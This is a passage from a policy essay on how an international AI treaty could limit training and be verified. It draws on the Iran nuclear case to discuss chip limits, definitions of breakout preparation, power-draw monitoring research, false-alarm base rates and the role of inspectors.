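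A milder version would limit how fast chips can exchange data. Training a large model requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished one does, so slow connections could obstruct training while still allowing finished models to run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) finds this approach promising but lists numerous drawbacks. Methods for spreading training across many small sites would weaken it. A state could also install faster cables, although the rewiring would take time.

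If an AI agreement limited how many chips a state could have, governments would not have to argue about intent, as they did over why Iran needed uranium enriched to 60 percent. A state that exceeded the limit would be in violation even if it used all its chips for a civilian purpose such as translation.

But such limits would start the same argument as the one over Iran's right to enrich, since states with no plan to cheat would feel punished. Equal limits would take the most from the states with the most chips, while unequal limits would leave some states permanently behind, which Salib expects China to reject. Iran accepted tight limits in return for sanctions relief, but it is hard to see what could compensate the United States or China for giving up most of their computing capacity.

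### Permitting capacity and forbidding conduct

An agreement could instead let states keep their data centers and forbid a short list of acts, such as training above a threshold. The MIRI draft mostly takes this approach. States would continue to earn money from AI, which would give them a reason to comply. Only members could own large clusters, which would give other states a reason to join. The central rule sets a numerical limit, so a state could not excuse a forbidden run by claiming a peaceful purpose.

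This kind of agreement would accept data centers as lawful from the start. That would avoid a dispute over the right to the technology, like Iran's decades-long fight to have other governments recognize its enrichment plants as lawful.

An AI agreement that permitted large data centers would repeat the dispute over whether anyone would detect in time a decision to break the limits. A large data center could pass the MIRI limit in an afternoon, so other governments would depend almost entirely on continuous monitoring of what the chips were computing. A general declaration would not be enough. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) gives the example of an AI company that claims to spend $1 billion of computing on weather simulations. The claim is suspicious, but nobody could tell whether it was true without examining the work more closely.

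Closer inspection would raise a dispute like the one over Parchin, the Iranian military site that inspectors waited more than three years to enter, because armed forces and intelligence agencies also run data centers. The MIRI draft allows less physical access at sensitive sites, but its commentary acknowledges that treating sites differently could make the agreement look unfair.

Covert breakout would also remain possible. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) estimates that under the MIRI rules a state could secretly train a model the size of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B for roughly $441 million, which many governments could afford.

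The two approaches work best in different places. A short breakout time is tolerable at a declared site because inspectors there would see the violation begin. No one would see it at a secret site, so any secret site must have too few machines to do much. The MIRI draft combines the approaches by limiting conduct at declared sites and allowing no more than 16 H100-equivalents anywhere else. That many chips would take about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. The draft also lets its governing council, initially the United States and China, cap the annual production of AI chips to prevent "rapid breakout". Gan's argument about growing capacity suggests that this cap should be standard in an agreement, although the MIRI draft leaves it optional.

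### A definition of preparation

If large data centers are lawful, any accusation made before a forbidden training run begins will be about preparing for one. A treaty that forbids or punishes preparation without defining it would repeat the dispute, now more than fifty years old, over what "manufacture" means in the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The MIRI draft only partly solves this problem. In Article I, states promise not to develop superintelligence or "seek to develop" it, which makes their purpose part of the rule. Article II then says that unauthorized development beyond the limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". This presumption is useful because a state that breaks a limit can't then argue about its motives, as Iran did over 60 percent enrichment. But it applies only after a state has broken a limit.

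Article XII covers the period before that and is much less precise. It allows a state to take "Protective Actions", including military strikes as a last resort, on credible evidence that another "imminently intends" to carry out activities aimed at superintelligence in violation of the agreement. The draft does not specify what evidence would be enough. American and Israeli officials disagreed over almost the same question in June 2025. A state could also strike first and leave the council to review the attack afterward. Because the council acts by consensus, the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself.

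A better definition would list acts and leave motives out. Preparation could mean any of the following, whatever the reason for it:

1. Assembling or connecting more chips than the limit allows outside a declared site.
2. Moving chips between sites, or speeding up the connections between them, without the required notice.
3. Disabling or deceiving monitoring equipment, or keeping inspectors away from it.
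4. Starting a run that needs approval without obtaining it, or dividing one run into parts that each stay under the threshold.
5. Secretly saving an unfinished model so that its training can continue later.
6. Doing research on the forbidden list.

The MIRI draft already prohibits several of these acts. For instance, it requires states to give 14 days' notice before moving chips and forbids states to hide or scatter them to avoid the rules. If one article listed such acts and made the right to respond depend on them, a government that wanted to use force would have to point to something another state had done.

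The definition should also say what does not count. Owning chips at declared sites, having spare electric power, employing experienced researchers and storing models that predate the agreement all add to latent capability. The Non-Proliferation Treaty never settled whether a state may hedge. An AI agreement could settle it by stating that all four are lawful, even for a government that values them partly because they keep its options open.

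If the agreement defines preparation by a list of acts, a leader's intercepted order to prepare a forbidden run would not count as preparation until someone carried it out. Few governments would agree to ignore such an order, so the agreement could let them use it to demand an immediate inspection, while reserving penalties for the listed acts.

Any list of preparatory acts will also go out of date as engineers find new ways to train models. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the treaty's technical body could immediately change the training thresholds, the cluster limit or the boundaries of forbidden research in an emergency. Each change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. The same procedure would suit a list of preparatory acts, since it would allow quick updates without letting one official change the rules permanently.

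## How inspectors could tell permitted AI capacity from preparation to break out

A list of forbidden acts is useful only if someone can observe the acts and say how sure they are. Outsiders often learned of an Iranian nuclear site years after work on it began, and sometimes had good evidence but described it badly. An AI agreement could avoid some of these failures by specifying in advance what states must declare and how inspectors must report.

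### Five tests from the Iranian record

Inspectors would need a stated definition of what counts as preparation to break out. The 2007 Estimate's definition of a weapons program left out declared enrichment, and the IAEA's 2025 finding about a "structured" program did not rule out a smaller one. The MIRI draft sets numerical limits for AI, so inspectors would at least know what to look for. Iran's case suggests adding a requirement that inspectors who report finding nothing also state the smallest effort they could have missed.

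**Early notice of new facilities.** Iran disclosed Fordow when construction was already under way. This suggests that an AI agreement should require governments to submit plans for a data center as soon as they decide to build it, as the IAEA's modified Code 3.1 does for nuclear facilities. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes borrowing another IAEA practice, design information verification, in which inspectors compare a building with its plans. In a data center, this would help to rule out hidden rooms full of undeclared chips.

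**A record of declared purposes.** Iran changed Fordow's declared purpose over time, and the sequence was more informative than any single declaration. The MIRI draft already requires states to report medium-sized training runs in advance. Iran's case suggests also keeping every old declaration, with the date and reason for each change. If a site went from running finished models to adjusting them and then to training new ones within a year, inspectors would have reason to visit even if each change was lawful.

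Inspectors waited more than three years to enter the suspect building at Parchin. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a draft agreement that provides for challenge inspections, which are visits to places that a member finds suspicious. But a council would have to approve them by consensus, so the United States or China could presumably block an inspection on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule, under which a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the convention's own council vote within 12 hours to stop it. The delay at Parchin suggests that an AI agreement should use that rule and set a deadline of days for entry.

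Governments may drop a limit rather than admit inspectors to check it. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* notes that the 1963 nuclear test ban left out underground tests, which would have required intrusive inspection. The article describes monitoring training computation as the most straightforward check on AI, because data centers and their power supplies are visible.

Analysts prepared an annex of alternative hypotheses for the 2007 Estimate on Iran, but the public saw only the main judgments. For each suspicious finding, an AI inspectorate could publish the best innocent explanation alongside the worrying one, state how well the evidence supports each, and say what evidence would change its conclusion. This proposal is also an inference from the Iranian record and does not appear in the MIRI draft.

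### Signs of a breakout, from weak to strong

The table sorts possible signs by how well they distinguish preparation to break out from permitted capacity. The ratings are judgments based on Iran's case, because nobody has measured how often each sign appears in states that are preparing to break out and in those that are not.

| Sign | Diagnostic value | Innocent explanation | What would test it |
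|---|---|---|---|
| Buying many AI chips | Low | Customers want more AI services | Compare purchases with the chips at declared sites |
| Building data centers | Low | The same demand, or ordinary cloud computing | Check the plans and visit before the chips arrive |
| Hiring AI researchers | Low | Work on permitted products or on safety | Interview them about their projects |
| Buying through front companies | Moderate; higher if open purchase is legal | Avoiding export controls | Trace the chips to their final location |
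| An undeclared cluster | High, unless the agreement exempts secret sites | Intelligence or military work, or a clerical error | Inspect it quickly and ask for a full declaration |
| A secret chain of command over AI training | High if well documented | A classified project that stays within the limits | Interview staff and find out what chips they control |
| Refusing agreed checks | High in peacetime, low after an attack | Fear of espionage or of being targeted | Offer a less intrusive check |

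A government planning a breakout would buy chips, build data centers and hire researchers, but so would almost any government with an AI industry. The detonators Iran developed were weak evidence for a similar reason. Purchases are stronger evidence when they don't match anything the state has declared, for example when customs records show 50,000 chips entering the country but no data center operator reports receiving them.

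Secret clusters can have innocent explanations. In May 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the White House had approved a secret request for $9 billion to buy advanced chips for American spy agencies. Officials feared the agencies were falling behind in using new AI models. If the United States joined an agreement and didn't declare a cluster built with those chips, Chinese analysts would struggle to tell it from a breakout project.

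An agreement could reduce this problem by requiring states to declare the location and size of every large cluster, including secret ones, and by limiting what inspectors may see inside. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also recommends building AI data centers away from sensitive military installations, so that monitoring them would reveal less about other activities. If a state could declare a secret site without exposing the work done there, failing to declare it would be much more suspicious.

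How strongly front companies suggest preparation to break out also depends on the rules. American prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro diverted $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips through an intermediary that was sending them on to China, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The buyers had an obvious reason to hide the purchases even if they planned no forbidden training run, because American export controls barred them from buying the chips openly. An agreement that let its members buy chips legally would mostly remove that reason.

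Export controls give Chinese companies a reason to hide purchases, and that is likely to remain true for now. In September 2026 the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials, but the proposal did not include export controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). If an agreement capped training but left the controls in place, inspectors would have to investigate many smugglers who were not preparing a breakout.

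A secret chain of command would be closer to direct evidence of intent. Mohsen Fakhrizadeh ran Iran's weapons work under several institutional names, and analysts learned more by tracing the people who worked for him than from the names. The AI equivalent might be a team that bypasses the usual ministries, answers to the head of government, and has its own budget and chips. But Fakhrizadeh's last organization also did conventional research, so inspectors could not tell from a secret reporting line alone what the team was working on.

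Refusing an inspection is a strong sign of preparation to break out only if the state had agreed to the check and could safely allow it. Iran's refusals since June 2025 are hard to interpret because its enemies might use inspection results to choose targets. Inspectors can learn more by offering a less intrusive check. A state worried about espionage might refuse to let anyone examine its software but accept a power meter outside the building. If it refused every version of the check, fear of espionage would be a less convincing explanation.

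### What inspectors can observe

#### Chips and buildings

Inspectors could begin with sales records, as the IAEA begins with declared uranium. Epoch AI cites reporting that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia had cataloged the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Inspectors could ask about such a gap, but it would not prove smuggling, because the missing processors could be in storage or on their way to another site.

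Epoch AI also estimated how many chips had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Public allegations covered almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. The group adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling and reached a central estimate of 660,000, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide mainly because it is unclear whether investigators detect a tenth of the smuggling or most of it.

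The researchers checked the figure by estimating it in two ways. Evidence of chips leaving legitimate supply chains gave about 530,000, and evidence from the resale market inside China gave about 700,000. The rough agreement is encouraging, but the estimates are not fully independent because they share some news reports as evidence.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind Plan A, is more optimistic about finding chips. It thinks governments could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips, according to *Introducing Plan A*, an essay by a contributor to the plan. Most are in huge data centers, and sales records would lead to many of the others. But Epoch AI's central estimate is that smuggled chips alone make up about 3 percent of the world's computing stock, twice the share that Plan A expects to remain hidden. Unless China helps to find the smuggled chips, 98.5 percent looks too high.

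Finding the last few chips is harder because a state that shows inspectors the chips it has still cannot prove that it has none elsewhere. Harack and colleagues list this problem among the main challenges of verification. To narrow the search, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests using satellite images, including infrared ones, and the records of companies that supply data centers with specialized equipment other than chips. It also proposes tamper-evident cameras like the IAEA's, which would help inspectors confirm that nobody had removed chips between visits.

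In a summary of Plan A, Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the monitoring hardware would initially cost single-digit billions of dollars, adding perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data center. They also say that about 99 percent of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centers that states could declare. For smaller undeclared clusters, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* relies on whistleblowers, challenge inspections and moving chips to fewer sites.

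#### Power use

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) tested power monitoring by clamping a sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. They recorded 930 five-second samples covering 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. Their software distinguished between training models, running finished ones and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, including for models it had not encountered before.

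Gargiulo and Kulp also tested four ways of disguising training. They prepared the software with three of the disguises and tested it on the fourth, leaving out each one in turn. In three of the four cases, the software caught at least 99 percent of the training. In the other it caught 48 to 88 percent, and an additional rule raised this to at least 98 percent. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent, so a state that used one would need more chips or more time.

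Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current that one H200 GPU drew during permitted work, then used a monitor to flag anything that did not match. Over a day of testing, the monitor detected all 188 episodes of hidden training, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one alarm during 8.8 hours of declared work.

The method needs a complete and honest record of the permitted work. When the record left out the chip's idle periods, the monitor raised an alarm almost constantly during idle time, so inspectors would have noticed the mistake. A dishonest record is more dangerous because the monitor may fail to raise an alarm when it should. Inspectors can catch some of these failures by running a known training job and checking that the alarm goes off.

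One false alarm in 8.8 hours is a good result for one chip, but at that rate a data center with 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. The true rate could be quite different, since Kimpson's figure is based on a single alarm, but an inspectorate would still need to combine readings instead of investigating each one.

A single meter on the power supply of a whole data center would be easier to install. Large training runs alternate about once a second between calculation and the exchange of results between chips, which uses less power. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated this pattern in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* and found that a meter taking two readings a second would be enough to detect it. Their method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1 percent of five-minute observations.

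A day contains 288 such observations, so even that low rate would give an innocent site about three false alarms a day. The researchers therefore combined each day's observations into one decision, which produced three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a large training run. The combined method still caught 87 percent of runs within a day under the most effective disguise they tried. In a small experiment, that disguise also nearly doubled the computation needed to train an equally good model. The researchers have not yet tested the method on power readings from a real multi-chip data center.

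An alarm from such a meter shows that power use has the rhythm of training. It does not show that anyone is training a model. Processing large batches of requests can produce a similar rhythm, as can a chip's own power controls. The meter would also react to permitted training. Power readings alone place only a weak limit on how much computation a site has done, as Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*

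This last weakness matters because the proposed treaties limit the total number of operations. A power meter could reveal probable training at a site declared only for running finished models, but it could not confirm that a licensed training run had stopped at 10²⁴ operations. An agreement could therefore confine training to a few designated sites, where inspectors would use closer checks, while they monitored the other sites mainly with power meters.

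#### Workload checks

Closer checks would examine the computation itself. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses meters inside chips that would count computing activity, and methods that would let a company prove certain facts about a run without revealing its code or data. The company could also save copies of a model at intervals during training for inspectors to compare with its declaration.

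Inspectors would need to know that the records were genuine. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary from Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong argues that developers should not be the only ones holding such records, and that cryptography can prove that something happened without disclosing the model. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) also include cryptographic proof among their approaches, alongside human oversight and infrastructure monitoring, but caution that the methods vary in maturity. Kimpson and colleagues say that some need tamper-resistant on-chip monitoring software that does not exist yet.

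#### People

None of these instruments can record a leader's decision, but someone who works for that leader might report it. Scher and colleagues note that data centers depend on many people besides AI researchers, including hardware vendors and cooling technicians. They propose interviews and whistleblower programs, partly to find hidden chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds that both have been used before and need no new technology, so they would be especially important if governments reached an agreement soon.

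A verification brief from the UN (2025) also recommends legal protection for whistleblowers, and says that AI companies' reports about themselves do not replace outside checks. No one can calculate an accuracy rate for whistleblowers as they can for a power sensor. The Iranian exiles who exposed Natanz later made claims that nobody had independently verified. Inspectors should treat a whistleblower's report mainly as a reason to look somewhere, then rely on what they find there.

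### Why most alarms would be false

Even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms when very few sites are breaking the rules. Suppose inspectors monitor 200 data centers, of which 2 are preparing to break out. Their test catches 90 percent of such sites and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. On average, it would flag about 12 sites, and about 10 of those would be false alarms.

- Of the 2 guilty sites, the test flags 1.8 on average.
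- Of the 198 innocent sites, it flags 9.9.
- Inspectors therefore get about 12 alarms, of which roughly 15 percent are right.

Even if no site were preparing to break out, inspectors would still get 10 alarms. If they announced each one as a suspected violation, they would soon lose credibility, and the states they had wrongly accused might start refusing checks.

A second test helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first's. Suppose it is as accurate as the first, and inspectors act only when both tests flag a site. The second test would clear 95 percent of the innocent sites that the first had flagged, leaving an average of about half a false alarm. About 77 percent of the remaining alarms would be right.

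| When inspectors act | Guilty sites flagged, of 2 | Innocent sites flagged, of 198 | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first test flags a site | 1.8 | 9.9 | 15 percent |
| Both tests flag it, with independent errors | 1.6 | 0.5 | 77 percent |
| Both tests flag it, but the second repeats half of the first test's false alarms | 1.6 | 5.0 | 25 percent |
| Either test flags it, with independent errors | 2.0 | 19.3 | 9 percent |

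Requiring both tests to agree raises the chance of missing a guilty site from 10 to 19 percent. Inspectors could limit this risk by using the first alarm to decide where to look more closely and by keeping the site under observation even if the second test is negative.

The third row shows why the choice of second test matters. Two power meters are a poor combination, because an innocent job that draws power in the same pattern as training would set off both. A power meter and a chip count work better together, because an unusual job would not make chips go missing. Similarly, if three governments report the same secret cluster but all learned of it from one defector, inspectors have only one piece of evidence.

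One alarm from this test would not reach even the 20 percent threshold in the simple decision rule for attacking Iran, so the sensible response would be to ask a question or make a visit. Two independent alarms would exceed that threshold but fall short of the 80 percent required under the more complex assumptions.

### Who should judge

In Iran's case, the IAEA could measure uranium and publish the results. National intelligence agencies could assess what Iran's leaders wanted, but they rarely showed their evidence.

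An AI inspectorate could do a job like the IAEA's. It would count chips, check buildings and power readings, and report which declarations it could not confirm. National agencies would keep judging intent whether or not a treaty allowed it, because no major power would leave that judgment entirely to an international body. The inspectorate should therefore give all members the same facts to interpret and avoid ruling on motives itself.

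Plan A would rely even more on national authorities. Rodriguez and Cox describe it as having no single global regulator, with each country regulating its own companies and able to verify what the others were doing. This suits the United States and China, which have the money and expertise to inspect each other. Smaller members would depend on what those two chose to tell them, so a common inspectorate would be more useful to them.

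Both systems need competent national institutions. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, several Chinese ministries, security services and technical bodies have an interest in AI risk, but none clearly has the authority to evaluate the most advanced models. Without a body that has this authority, American officials might get different answers from different ministries and mistake confusion for concealment.

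The inspectorate would also need intelligence from its members, because instruments at declared sites cannot find undeclared sites. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) explains that IAEA inspectors likewise rely on tips that national intelligence agencies choose to give them. Iran dismissed documents because they came from Israel, but that argument became much weaker after inspectors collected uranium particles themselves.

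The conflict of interest would be worse for AI. The United States and China would probably supply most of the intelligence about each other, and each could gain commercially if inspectors shut down a rival's data center. Some false leads would also be easy to make. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, predicts that AI will flood intelligence agencies with disinformation and noise, making human sources more important.

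The IAEA's experience suggests some rules for handling such tips, though they are inferences from Iran rather than existing AI proposals:

- The inspectorate should record which state supplied each tip and whether other tips came from the same original source.
- A tip could justify an inspection by itself, but a penalty should require something that inspectors had measured or found.
- The accused state should see as much of the evidence as possible without exposing a source, and should have a fixed time to reply.
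- Inspectors should note tips that prove false, so that a government that keeps making bad accusations loses influence.

The second rule would sometimes protect a guilty state, which might clear a site before inspectors arrived, as Iran did at Lavisan-Shian. But if an inspectorate imposed penalties based on a rival's documents, the accused state would soon claim the documents were forged, as Iran did, and the inspectorate would often be unable to rebut the claim.

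### Whether AI would move too fast for judgments of intent

The IAEA and the American agencies took months or years to reach their judgments about Iran. A data center with 100,000 H100 chips could exceed MIRI's training limit in about seven hours. A forbidden run might therefore be over before analysts agreed on what a government intended.

The objection is right about large declared sites, but inspectors there could treat an alarm as a technical event and respond without first judging intent. If a site declared only for running models appeared to be training one, its operator would have to pause the work and explain it, whatever the reason. In Kimpson's test, the typical delay before an alarm was three seconds. Even with the best disguise that Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated, a meter for a whole data center flagged 75 percent of runs within six hours. An innocent operator would lose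 some time and money during a pause, but a mistaken sanction or attack would do much more harm.

Governments would then have time to ask about motives, which they could do over a direct line. The United States and China are already working on an emergency channel for AI incidents, according to Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026). If the operator refused to pause, that would be a clear violation and stronger evidence of intent than the first alarm.

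Secret sites need a different approach because inspectors would have no meter there. *Introducing Plan A* reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that a state training AI on the hidden 1.5 percent of its chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. If that is right, intelligence agencies would have years to find the project. But the estimate depends on inspectors finding nearly all the other chips, and Epoch AI's smuggling figures make that less certain. The essay also warns that better chips and methods may eventually let a small, easily hidden cluster train a dangerous model. Inspectors would then have much less time to find the cluster.

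The objection is strongest if a state leaves the agreement openly. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* cites a criticism by the researcher Tom Davidson, who calls the large stock of permitted computing power "dry tinder" because states could quickly redirect it to the research they had held back if the agreement broke down. Better inspection would not prevent this, since everyone would already know where the chips were and what their owners intended to do. Only limiting the chips themselves would give other governments more time.
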